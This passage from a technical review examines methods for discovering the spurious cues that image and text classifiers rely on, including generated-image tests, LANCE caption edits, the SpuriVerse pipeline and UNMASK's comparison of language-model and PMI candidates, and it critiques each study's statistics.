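| Fly, "it is on a flower" | 0.48% → 4.11% | bee: 0.0014% → 0.72% |
| Crayfish, "it is in a net" | 0.93% → 6.31% | chainlink fence: 0.00047% → 1.73% |

Counting how often the classifier gives a specific wrong label links the flower to the answer "bee", which B2T's result for ants could not do. The relative increases are large (497 times for bees), but the classifier still answered "bee" for less than 1% of the flies on flowers. The method can also turn up a weak cue. When Wiles and colleagues put the Persian cats in snow, the classifier answered "snow leopard" for 0.016% of the pictures, five times as often as with a green background.

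They repeated the test with the generator DALL·E 2 and with real photographs from Google Image Search, using 30 images per condition. The p-values here are from a two-sided Fisher test on their counts:

| Images | Wrong label | Without the cue | With the cue | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DALL·E 2 | fly as bee | 0 | 9 | 0.002 |
| DALL·E 2 | crayfish as fence | 0 | 4 | 0.11 |
| Google | fly as bee | 0 | 2 | 0.49 |
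| Google | crayfish as fence | 0 | 4 | 0.11 |

With a third generator, Stable Diffusion, failures rose from 4 to 16 for crayfish (p = 0.002) but only from 1 to 2 for flies. Wiles and colleagues conclude that the failures extend to real photographs. Failures rose in every comparison, as predicted, but neither increase on real photographs is significant, and 30 images are too few to detect an effect of that size reliably.

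Because every picture is generated from scratch, adding "it is on a flower" to the prompt can change more than the flower. Hoverflies feed on flowers and look like bees or wasps, so the prompt might produce more hoverflies and fewer houseflies. The classifier would then make more mistakes because of the kind of insect rather than the flower.

### Edited captions, edited images

*LANCE* (Prabhu, Yenamandra and colleagues, 2023) changes one thing in an existing photograph. BLIP-2 captions the photograph, and a language model (LLaMA-7B, fine-tuned on about 600 edits from GPT-3.5) alters the caption's subject, object, background, adjective or style. A filter removes edits that come too close to the label. Stable Diffusion then regenerates the photograph from the new caption, using a technique that preserves as much of the original as possible.

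The experiment includes two controls. One regenerates each photograph from its unchanged caption, which shows whether the processing alone confuses a classifier. The other replaces a random word. These are the accuracies on photographs from the 15 Hard ImageNet classes:

| Images | ResNet-50 | ViT-B | ConvNext | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 79.9% | 85.4% | 85.4% | 56.3% |
| Regenerated, same caption | 79.9% | 85.4% | 85.2% | 55.9% |
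| Random word replaced | 78.8% | 81.9% | 85.8% | 50.1% |
| LANCE edit | 74.0% | 79.0% | 81.2% | 48.3% |

Regenerating the images without editing them barely reduced the classifier's accuracy. For individual classes, Prabhu and colleagues group similar edits and look for those that changed the classifier's confidence most. They found that ResNet-50 recognises dog sleds partly by the breed of dog, since replacing huskies with schnauzers made it miss the sled. Errors in existing data might never have suggested this, because photographs of schnauzers pulling sleds are rare. LANCE doesn't depend on such errors because it can start from images that the classifier gets right.

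Prabhu and colleagues use the absolute change in confidence, which is a weakness because an edit that raises confidence counts as much as one that lowers it, and random fluctuations never cancel out. A signed average like Δ above would distinguish a cue that helps the classifier from an edit that changes its confidence in no consistent direction.

### From 11,225 errors to 124 cues

*Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) begins with the errors of GPT-4o on multiple-choice questions about images and ends with generated images, so it covers almost the whole route from an error to a tested cue. The number of candidates shrank at each stage:

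| Stage | Remaining | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 55,911 | |
| GPT-4o answers wrongly | 11,225 | 20% |
| GPT-4o attributes the error to a spurious correlation | 1,717 | 15% |
| Human reviewers agree | 194 | 11% |
| Generated images support the cue | 124 | 64% |

Two members of the research team reviewed the cases that GPT-4o had accepted and rejected 89% of them, though they could also revise a proposed cue instead of rejecting it. The rejections are partly due to the published prompt, in which GPT-4o is told that the error "is most likely due to spurious correlation" and asked for the top two attributes.

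In the final stage, GPT-4o wrote two descriptions of a scene with the same correct answer, one with the cue and one without. In one example, the weather is sunny in both descriptions, but a person holds an umbrella in only one. Stable Diffusion made ten images from each description, and people checked them. A cue passed if at least one of three models (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen-VL-Max) was at least 30 percentage points more accurate on the images without it.

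That threshold is low for such small groups. Scores of 10 out of 10 without the cue and 7 out of 10 with it are enough to pass, but Fisher's test gives them a p-value of 0.21. If a cue had no effect and a model was right half of the time, the model would show a gap of 30 points or more about 13% of the time. If three such models made independent mistakes, at least one would show that gap about 34% of the time. On those assumptions, as many as 37 of the 124 cues could have passed by chance, but chance would not explain the rest.

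Some of the cues that passed the test are also not shortcuts in the sense used here. The categories include mistaking a mannequin for a person and overlooking someone in a corner because another figure is jumping in the middle. Adding the mannequin changes the answer, so the test works as intended. But a model can confuse a mannequin with a person because they look alike, without having learned a misleading correlation. As with correlated words, someone who knows the task has to decide whether a feature that affects the prediction is spurious.

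### When an edit changes more than the cue

Image generators learn correlations from their training data, so editing one attribute of an image often changes others. When Prabhu and colleagues changed "woman" to "lifeguard", the generator also made the person muscular and altered their apparent gender. Changing "people" to "athletes" altered apparent race. If a classifier's prediction changed after the lifeguard edit, the cause could be the job, the build or the apparent gender.

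Sometimes the edit removes the object that the label refers to. For example, changing the typewriter to a stapler in a picture of a space bar leaves no space bar to recognise. In a study with 15 people and 50 edited images, the original label was still plausible for 95% of the images. The other 5% could explain much of the measured drop in accuracy. If ResNet-50 would normally get 80% of those images right and is now marked wrong on all of them, they account for 4 of the 5.8 points of accuracy it loses on LANCE's edited images.

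Generated images have the same problem. Wiles and colleagues found that Imagen drew the wrong object for 1.45% of unambiguous prompts, twice the rate at which the classifier labelled flies on flowers as bees. Some of those labels may therefore have been correct, because Imagen may have drawn a bee. About 9% of the crayfish it drew were blue, compared with an estimated 1 in 10,000 in nature. Its images also tended to be easier to classify. The classifier failed on 0.48% of the generated flies but on 8% of the flies in ImageNet's test set, so failure rates on generated images are a poor guide to how often a classifier will fail in use.

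Several controls can help:

- Regenerating the image without an edit, as LANCE does, measures the effect of the processing.
- A placebo edit, which changes something irrelevant over a similar area, measures the effect of disturbing the image.
- Editing in both directions, by adding the cue where it is missing and removing it where it is present, should move the prediction in opposite directions.
- People who don't know the hypothesis can check whether the label still holds and list everything else that changed.

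Pasting real photographs together avoids some of the image generator's biases, although the edges may look unnatural. Edits to sentences, such as those in *UNMASK*, are easier to inspect, but they too can accidentally change the correct label.

### Who checks the checker

When one language model proposes a hypothesis and another judges it, their agreement is weaker evidence if they make the same mistakes. Suppose a validator accepts 20% of false hypotheses. If a second validator has the same error rate but makes independent mistakes, both accept 4% of false hypotheses. If the second instead accepts 60% of the false hypotheses that the first accepted, both accept 12%.

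The risk is greatest when the same model proposes and judges a hypothesis. It may show self-preference, which means rating its own output above equally good output from elsewhere. In *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, GPT-4o explained its own errors, and people rejected 89% of the resulting cases. This is consistent with self-preference but doesn't demonstrate it, because the leading prompt could also explain the result and no other model judged the same cases. A proper test would have the proposer, a model from another family and a group of people judge the same hypotheses.

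Using a different model family helps only if its mistakes differ. Hosseini and colleagues measured how much the suggestions of different language models overlap. On COCO, 43% of the suggestions from Gemini 2.5 Flash and 42% of those from Qwen2.5 72B were nearly equivalent to one of GPT-4's, and over 60% were at least closely related. For howler monkeys, all three models suggested rain, fruit and insects. Hosseini and colleagues take this overlap as reassurance that the choice of model hardly matters, but it is also a warning to users who want a second opinion that models from different companies share many expectations about what belongs in a picture.

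Similar caution applies to judgments. In D5, the proposer came from OpenAI and the validator, Flan-T5, came from Google, yet Flan-T5 overestimated all thirteen confirmed differences. Some of the overestimate is a selection effect, because D5 kept hypotheses that Flan-T5 had scored highly. Even so, the result means that a validator from a different model family is no substitute for human labels.

A validator that works differently from the language model that proposed the hypothesis is more independent than a second language model. For example, a program can check whether a sentence contains "never", and equipment records can show which machine took an X-ray. Editing the input to change the suspected cue also leaves less for the validator to do, because the result comes from the classifier's own output. People only have to confirm that the edit changed the cue and left the correct label unchanged.

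Human labels can also be wrong, so checking could continue indefinitely. It can reasonably stop when the labeling mistakes that remain possible are too small to change the conclusion. Suppose a validator finds a cue in 50% of the classifier's errors and 15% of its correct predictions, with a true-positive rate of 0.90 in both groups. If the audit shows that the validator's false-positive rate among the errors could be as high as 0.25, the cue is still present in at least (0.50 − 0.25) / (0.90 − 0.25), or 38%, of the errors. It is present in at most 17% of the correct predictions, even if the validator has no false positives there. Further auditing might change the size of the gap, but the cue would still be more common among the errors.

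How much confirmation a hypothesis needs also depends on its intended use. Someone deciding which photographs to collect next can stop after the test on new examples, because the classifier fails on those images whatever the reason. But a claim that a classifier relies on chest tubes to diagnose pneumothorax needs an intervention, with a radiologist checking the edited scans.

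## Language-model candidates and word statistics compared on the same data

Only one published study, Ravuru and Srivastava's August 2026 paper on the UNMASK pipeline, seems to put candidate cues from a language model and from word statistics through the same later stages on the same data. In UNMASK, GPT-4o proposes cues from unlabelled training texts rather than from a classifier's errors, so the study doesn't test the error-reading pipelines described earlier.

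### Hypotheses that a program can run

For natural language inference, GPT-4o received 5,000 sentence pairs from MNLI in batches of 40 and could return up to five patterns per batch. It produced 625 candidates, the maximum for 125 batches, so it seems to have returned five patterns for every batch. Its instructions were to find patterns that recur in the batch and aren't needed for the task.

Ravuru and Srivastava withheld the labels so that GPT-4o couldn't tailor its patterns to them. This is only a partial safeguard, because GPT-4o can usually tell whether one sentence contradicts another. The prompt also lists word overlap between the two sentences and the ratio of their lengths as examples of what a pattern may measure. Four of the final ten features measure one or the other, so the claim that UNMASK "independently rediscovers" the known overlap shortcut is too strong.

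Each candidate comes with a line of Python code that is true or false of any example. One of them amounts to this:

words in the second sentence > 1.5 × words in the first sentence

A program evaluates such a predicate the same way every time. It can count the cue across the dataset, check that an edit has removed it, and sort examples into groups for retraining. Language models evaluate predicates less reliably. Ravuru and Srivastava compared language models' answers with a program's on ten simple features. Qwen3-32B's answers matched the program's 93.9% of the time overall, but only 84.8% of the time on features that combined conditions. Gemini Flash Lite's answers matched 58.2% of the time on those combined features.

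The code can also be wrong. Qwen3-32B checks each expression against its description and the results of running it, and GPT-4o rewrites the ones that fail, but at least one mismatch remained. A feature described as contradictory absolute terms across the two sentences is true whenever "never", "none", "nothing" or "nowhere" appears in exactly one of them, even if the other has no contrasting word such as "always".

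These are the numbers left after each stage, for MNLI and for CivilComments, a dataset of online comments labelled toxic or not toxic:

| Stage | MNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates from GPT-4o | 625 | 1,695 |
| Similar descriptions merged | 395 | 506 |
| Faulty expressions repaired or dropped | 301 | 418 |
| Similar candidates that cover the same examples merged | 172 | 223 |
| Top ten after the statistical filter | 10 | 10 |
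| Passed the reliance screen (BERT / RoBERTa) | 10 / 10 | 10 / 10 |
| Confirmed by edits (BERT / RoBERTa) | 9 / 6 | 10 / 10 |

The statistical filter tests every candidate against every label, which makes 516 tests for MNLI. It uses Fisher's exact test with a Benjamini–Hochberg correction on 70% of the examples and repeats the test on the other 30%. A candidate must have an odds ratio of at least 1.5 both times. The filter also drops candidates that predict their label less than 35% of the time, and those that cover more than 90% of a label's examples, since these may be part of what the label means. It then ranks the rest by the average of log odds ratio, coverage and precision. Ravuru and Srivastava keep only the top ten, so more than ten candidates may have passed the filter.

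The proposer, GPT-4o, was given all 5,000 examples, including the 30%. This overlap matters less than it would if the examples had also been marked as errors or non-errors.

### Ten features, three cues

These are the ten MNLI features. The drop is the average fall in BERT's probability for the label after an edit removes the feature:

| Feature | Label | Odds ratio | Edited pairs | Drop (points) | BERT | RoBERTa |
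|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two shared words | entailment | 3.49 | 106 | 15.0 | yes | yes |
| Over 50% shared words | entailment | 3.18 | 188 | 13.2 | yes | yes |
| Over 40% overlap of all words | entailment | 3.08 | 141 | 11.4 | yes | yes |
| Negation in second sentence | contradiction | 2.86 | 421 | 7.9 | yes | yes |
| "Never", "none" etc. in one sentence only | contradiction | 5.58 | 152 | 8.6 | yes | yes |
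| Second sentence over 1.5 times as long | neutral | 3.26 | 93 | 11.1 | yes | yes |
| "There", "is" etc., then "no" or "none" | contradiction | 5.39 | 78 | 6.8 | yes | no |
| "And", "but" etc., then "never" or "always" | contradiction | 3.35 | 75 | 6.7 | yes | no |
| Opposite absolutes in the two sentences | contradiction | 8.05 | 47 | 10.1 | yes | no |
| "Always", "all" or "every", then "never", "none" or "no" | contradiction | 10.01 | 27 | 7.4 | no | no |

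The ten features reflect three cues: word overlap, negation (with related absolutes) and length. Both classifiers rely on all three. The three features that only BERT uses are narrower combinations within the negation group, so the counts of nine features for BERT and six for the other classifier overstate the difference between them.

The feature with the odds ratio of 10.01 appears in only about six pairs, five of which are contradictions, because it covers 1.0% of the roughly 500 contradictions in the 30% sample and 83% of the pairs with the feature are contradictions. One more pair with the feature but a different label would have halved the odds ratio. Five contradictions out of six pairs also gives an uncorrected p-value of 0.018, which *UNMASK* lists as corrected.

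The edits are also inconclusive. Ravuru and Srivastava calculate that, at a 5% significance threshold, their test had a 34% chance of detecting an effect of the size they measured. At the 1% threshold they used, the chance is only about 15%, and the same effect would have needed around 70 pairs to be significant.

### The screen and the edits

Before making any edits, UNMASK runs a check that takes less computation, using examples that contain the cue but whose correct label isn't the one the cue suggests. If a classifier relies on negation to recognise contradictions, it should wrongly answer "contradiction" more often for neutral or entailed pairs with "never" than for those without it.

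All ten features passed this screen on both classifiers and both datasets, including the four that the edits later failed to confirm on RoBERTa. Ravuru and Srivastava acknowledge that an elevated rate can have other causes. For example, neutral pairs containing "never" may be closer to contradictions and so harder to classify.

For the decisive test, GPT-4o rewrites an example to remove the feature while keeping the correct label. The program confirms the removal, and Qwen3-32B then labels the new pair without being told the expected label. If an edit is rejected, GPT-4o receives feedback and can refine it up to three times. UNMASK counts a feature as used if the probability of the label associated with it falls by more than 3 percentage points on average and a paired t-test gives a p-value under 0.01.

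One reviewer checked 100 accepted edits and found that 94 had kept the correct label (45 of 50 for inference and 49 of 50 for toxic comments). The five inference failures were borderline, such as "never" becoming "rarely", which can turn a contradiction into a neutral pair. Even a few such failures matter when the effects are small. If a tenth of the edits lowered the probability of contradiction by 50 points because the right answer had changed, the average would fall by 5 points, about half or more of the drop measured for each contradiction feature. However, RoBERTa's probabilities hardly moved on the same edits for pairs with "there" and "no", which would be unlikely if many of those edits had changed the label.

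Other edits may remove too little. In Ravuru and Srivastava's printed example, the second sentence denies that temples in Nepal may take the pagoda form "because no one knows this construction style". The edited sentence says the temples "cannot" use the form because the style is "unknown". The program counts the negation as removed because its list of 21 words includes "can't" but not "cannot". The prompt forbids swapping in such synonyms. This kind of edit tests whether the classifier responds to particular words, and it could miss a reliance on negation in general.

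Removing overlap has the opposite problem, because it means rewording much of a sentence. If the paraphrase makes the inference harder, even a classifier without the shortcut might be less sure of an entailment. The study has no control edit that rewords the sentence but keeps the overlap, which would measure this effect. There is still good evidence that BERT uses overlap from HANS, a test set in which the two sentences share their words whether or not one follows from the other. On the pairs where the second sentence doesn't follow from the first, BERT was right only 9.5% of the time.

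### Why joint removal overstates single effects

When an example contains several features, GPT-4o tries to remove all of them in one edit. The temple edit removed four features. UNMASK then attributes the entire change in probability to each removed feature.

In a constructed example, a classifier rates a comment that mentions Muslims and calls someone stupid as 90% likely to be toxic. Removing only "stupid" lowers this to 30%, removing only "Muslims" lowers it to 80%, and removing both lowers it to 20%. The separate effects are 60 and 10 points, but joint removal assigns 70 points to each word. A word with no effect would also get 70 points if it were in the same comment. Ravuru and Srivastava therefore describe the measured change as an upper bound on a feature's own contribution.

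A stricter test on CivilComments removes one feature and keeps the others. Nine of the ten features still passed on BERT. The exception was interjections, which had an average effect of 24.3 points when removed jointly with other features but failed when removed alone (p = 0.068). There is no such test for MNLI, where the negation features overlap heavily. Every pair with "no" or "none" in the second sentence also has the general negation feature, so the 6.8-point drop for "there" followed by "no" could be entirely due to "no".

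### Reliance on words that matter

Of the thirteen film-review features that failed the last stage, five came from SST-2 (short review sentences), with an average change of 0.26 points, and eight came from IMDB (full reviews), with an average change of 0.67 points. Ravuru and Srivastava expected this result. They explain that words like "superb" correlate with praise because such words are what the task measures, and conclude that the causal test works as a filter.

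The CivilComments results contradict this explanation. Insults such as "idiot" and "stupid" help make a comment toxic at least as much as "superb" helps make a review positive. Yet removing them had the largest effect of any feature, 66.8 points on BERT, and UNMASK lists them as a shortcut. So the test doesn't separate legitimate words from misleading ones. The null results probably occurred because the edited reviews still contained other praise, whereas a comment that stays toxic without its insult may be much harder to recognise as toxic.

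Repairing a classifier by making it ignore such words would be a mistake. Bansal and Sharma (2023), in *Controlling Learned Effects to Reduce Spurious Correlations in Text Classifiers*, warn that this can backfire when a feature really does affect the correct label. They estimate the feature's effect on the label and train the classifier to match it, so a feature with no real effect gets no weight and "idiot" keeps the weight its effect justifies.

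"Frequent use of 'you'" is a more convincing shortcut among the CivilComments features. Comments that address someone directly may often be insults, but the word itself is harmless. Removing it lowered BERT's probability for "toxic" by 39.7 points (again with joint removal).

### The comparison on toxic comments

CivilComments has annotations for eight identities that a comment may mention: male, female, LGBTQ, Christian, Muslim, other religion, Black and White. Crossing these with the two labels gives 16 groups, the same ones *Just Train Twice* uses, and a comment that mentions two identities belongs to two groups. A classifier that treats identity words as signs of toxicity will wrongly flag harmless comments about these people. Worst-group accuracy here is computed over these 16 groups.

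To compare sources of candidates, Ravuru and Srivastava kept the repair method fixed. Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR) leaves a trained network as it is and retrains only its last layer. For each cue, it takes equal numbers of toxic and non-toxic comments with and without the cue. The baselines used the ten words with the highest PMI, PMI words that had passed UNMASK's statistical filter, and GPT-4o's candidates without any filter. These are the results for BERT, with the standard deviation over three training runs:

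| Source of candidates | Filter | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None (no debiasing) | – | 58.97% ± 1.32 |
| PMI | none | 64.80% ± 6.91 |
| Language model | none | 65.10% ± 4.21 |
| PMI | statistical | 68.19% ± 0.85 |
| Language model | statistical | 70.67% ± 2.79 |
| Language model (full UNMASK) | statistical and edits | 71.84% ± 1.94 |

An earlier study that applied DFR to groups labelled by hand reported 70.1%, so UNMASK did about as well without those labels.

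Without a filter, the language model's candidates were only 0.3 points better than PMI's, a negligible difference given the spread between runs. The statistical filter added 3.4 points to PMI and 5.6 points to the language model's candidates. Most of the improvement over raw PMI therefore depends on the filter. GPT-4o's candidates seem useful mainly because the filter has better options to select from.

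UNMASK scores 3.65 points higher than filtered PMI, but the gap is 2.5 points when both use the same filter. Ravuru and Srivastava attribute the whole 3.65 points to the language model's candidates because both methods went through the same statistical validator. However, UNMASK's 71.84% also benefits from a test with edits, which removed the interjection feature, and the PMI words were not tested this way. With three runs each, a t-test gives a p-value of about 0.26 for the 2.5-point gap and 0.07 for the 3.65-point gap. The language model's advantage is plausible, but three runs are too few to establish it.

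The choice of language model may not matter much. When Ravuru and Srivastava replaced GPT-4o with the open model gpt-oss-120b on MNLI, the open model proposed nine of GPT-4o's ten final features. Using Qwen3-32B as the judge, they found that the two final lists shared eight features. They ran only the discovery and filtering stages with gpt-oss-120b, so the effect of the switch on a repaired classifier's accuracy is unknown.

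### Insults and identities

The features differ more clearly than the accuracies. PMI's top ten words for CivilComments are all insults, and none refers to any of the eight identities. UNMASK's features include words for six of the eight, all except male and female. GPT-4o had no access to the identity annotations, but it could easily have proposed without them that a toxicity classifier might react to mentions of race or religion.

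The comparison is somewhat unfair to PMI, because it sets ten single words against ten lists of words, which can be as long as the one for MNLI's negation feature. Insults are the strongest signs of toxicity, so identity words may have ranked just below them. Grouping the top few hundred PMI words by meaning would have been a stronger baseline.

Naming identities also mattered little for accuracy. Raw PMI named none and still raised worst-group accuracy by 5.8 points. The way DFR picks its data may explain this. Toxic comments are a minority in CivilComments, but DFR uses equal numbers of toxic and non-toxic comments for every cue, so retraining should make BERT more likely to classify comments as toxic whatever the cue is. That would help BERT's worst group before the repair, which was toxic comments that mention Christians. Even an irrelevant cue such as the word "Tuesday" might produce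 some of the gain. The study doesn't include that control, so these accuracies are weak evidence that a method has found the right cue.

### The reversal

The ranking reverses with another repair method, Product of Experts (PoE). PoE trains a small model on the cues alone and gives less weight to examples that this model predicts confidently, so the main classifier learns mostly from the rest. With PoE, UNMASK's features gave a worst-group accuracy of 65.96% ± 0.99, while PMI's gave 69.34% ± 1.09. The same t-test gives a p-value of about 0.02, so the evidence for PMI's lead with PoE is stronger than the evidence for UNMASK's lead with DFR.

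UNMASK was more accurate than the average of the three baselines on all eight groups of non-toxic comments (by 0.1 to 6.1 points) and less accurate on all eight groups of toxic ones (by 0.9 to 5.9 points). Ravuru and Srivastava conclude that PoE suppressed the link between identity and toxicity more strongly with UNMASK's features. BERT then flagged fewer non-toxic comments about these groups but missed more toxic ones.

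One would expect this if UNMASK had identified the shortcut correctly. The score fell because the worst group happened to be a toxic one. The methods' averages over all 16 groups were within 0.6 points of each other, and BERT with no debiasing (77.67%) scored about the same as UNMASK (77.64%).

Two measures also conflict on MNLI. DFR reduced the average effect of the edits on BERT by 62%, an apparent improvement, but worst-group accuracy fell from 62.1% to 37.9%. Retraining may have made BERT's predictions less confident overall, so that any edit would change its probabilities less.

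Ravuru and Srivastava also compared the sources of candidates on HANS, with PoE as the repair method:

| Source of candidates | HANS accuracy | Accuracy on non-entailed pairs with overlapping words |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52.4% | 9.5% |
| PMI | 60.5% | 40.1% |
| PMI, filtered | 60.5% | 39.6% |
| Language model, unfiltered | 60.5% | 39.9% |
| UNMASK | 63.8% | 54.3% |

Each of the three baselines had only one training run, while UNMASK's average in the last column covers three runs, which scored 51%, 75% and 37%. The lowest was worse than every baseline. The unfiltered language model again did no better than PMI. PMI raised accuracy on the overlap test by about 30 points, even though it can only list single words and so cannot express overlap.

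### What an expression can and can't capture

Expressions cover far more than single words. Ravuru and Srivastava ran the discovery and filtering stages on RewardBench2, a collection of answers that people preferred or rejected. In one part of the collection, nine of the top ten features concerned length or formatting. For example, having more than 300 words or more than three bullet points was associated with rejection. A count of single words would not have found these features. In another part, the names of the Harry Potter houses were associated with preferred answers (odds ratio 3.6), a feature few people would have listed in advance.

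The highest odds ratio, 161, was in the part that tests safety, for answers that refuse a request for personal information. Refusing is presumably the safe response to such a request, so this is another strong correlation that isn't spurious. There was no classifier to test on RewardBench2, so these results don't show that a classifier relies on any of these features.

In the part on following precise instructions, none of the 95 candidates passed. Ravuru and Srivastava say they can't tell whether that data has no surface cues or has only cues that their expressions can't describe. UNMASK can't capture topic, style or tone, so it could not have tested D5's "informal tone" or DISCERN's articles that debate regulation.

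A word list can also be a poor stand-in for the concept it is named after. *What Is Wrong with My Model?* (2024) points out a similar problem with automatically discovered error slices. A model that does badly on a slice often does not do badly on the full set of examples of the same concept. The paper's system, SemSlicer, starts from a criterion stated in words and searches for every example that meets it. This approach would include "cannot" under negation, but unlike a fixed program, it is not certain to return the same answer every time.

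### The missing comparison with error-reading proposers

No published study seems to have compared word statistics with a language model that reads a classifier's errors on the same data. *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (2025) is the closest work on the language-model side. In it, a language model is shown questions that an AI system got wrong and is asked which features of the text distinguish them from questions the system got right. The prompts include "contains negation words in the question" as an example answer, so a model that returned this hypothesis might only be repeating the prompt.

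*Understanding and Mitigating Classification Errors Through Interpretable Token Patterns* (Hedderich, Klakow and colleagues, 2023) uses PREMISE, a statistical method, to find word patterns in errors without a language model. For images, *CB-SLICE* compares its explanations qualitatively with those of B2T and Domino. It computes B2T's keyword scores separately for each error slice, which avoids blending unrelated causes into one direction. The comparison includes no statistics on words and labels.

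UNMASK's later stages would suit such a test. One could give PREMISE and a language model the same held-out errors and correct predictions from RoBERTa, then turn both sets of hypotheses into expressions. These would go through the same filter and edits as PMI words and candidates from unlabelled text. The number of cues the edits confirm for each source would measure discovery without depending on a repair method. RoBERTa would be the more informative classifier because the edits failed to confirm four of the ten MNLI features on it, and a method given its errors might not have proposed those four. Cost is unlikely to be the obstacle, since a full run of UNMASK on MNLI cost $9.54 in language-model fees, including $6.89 for writing the edits.
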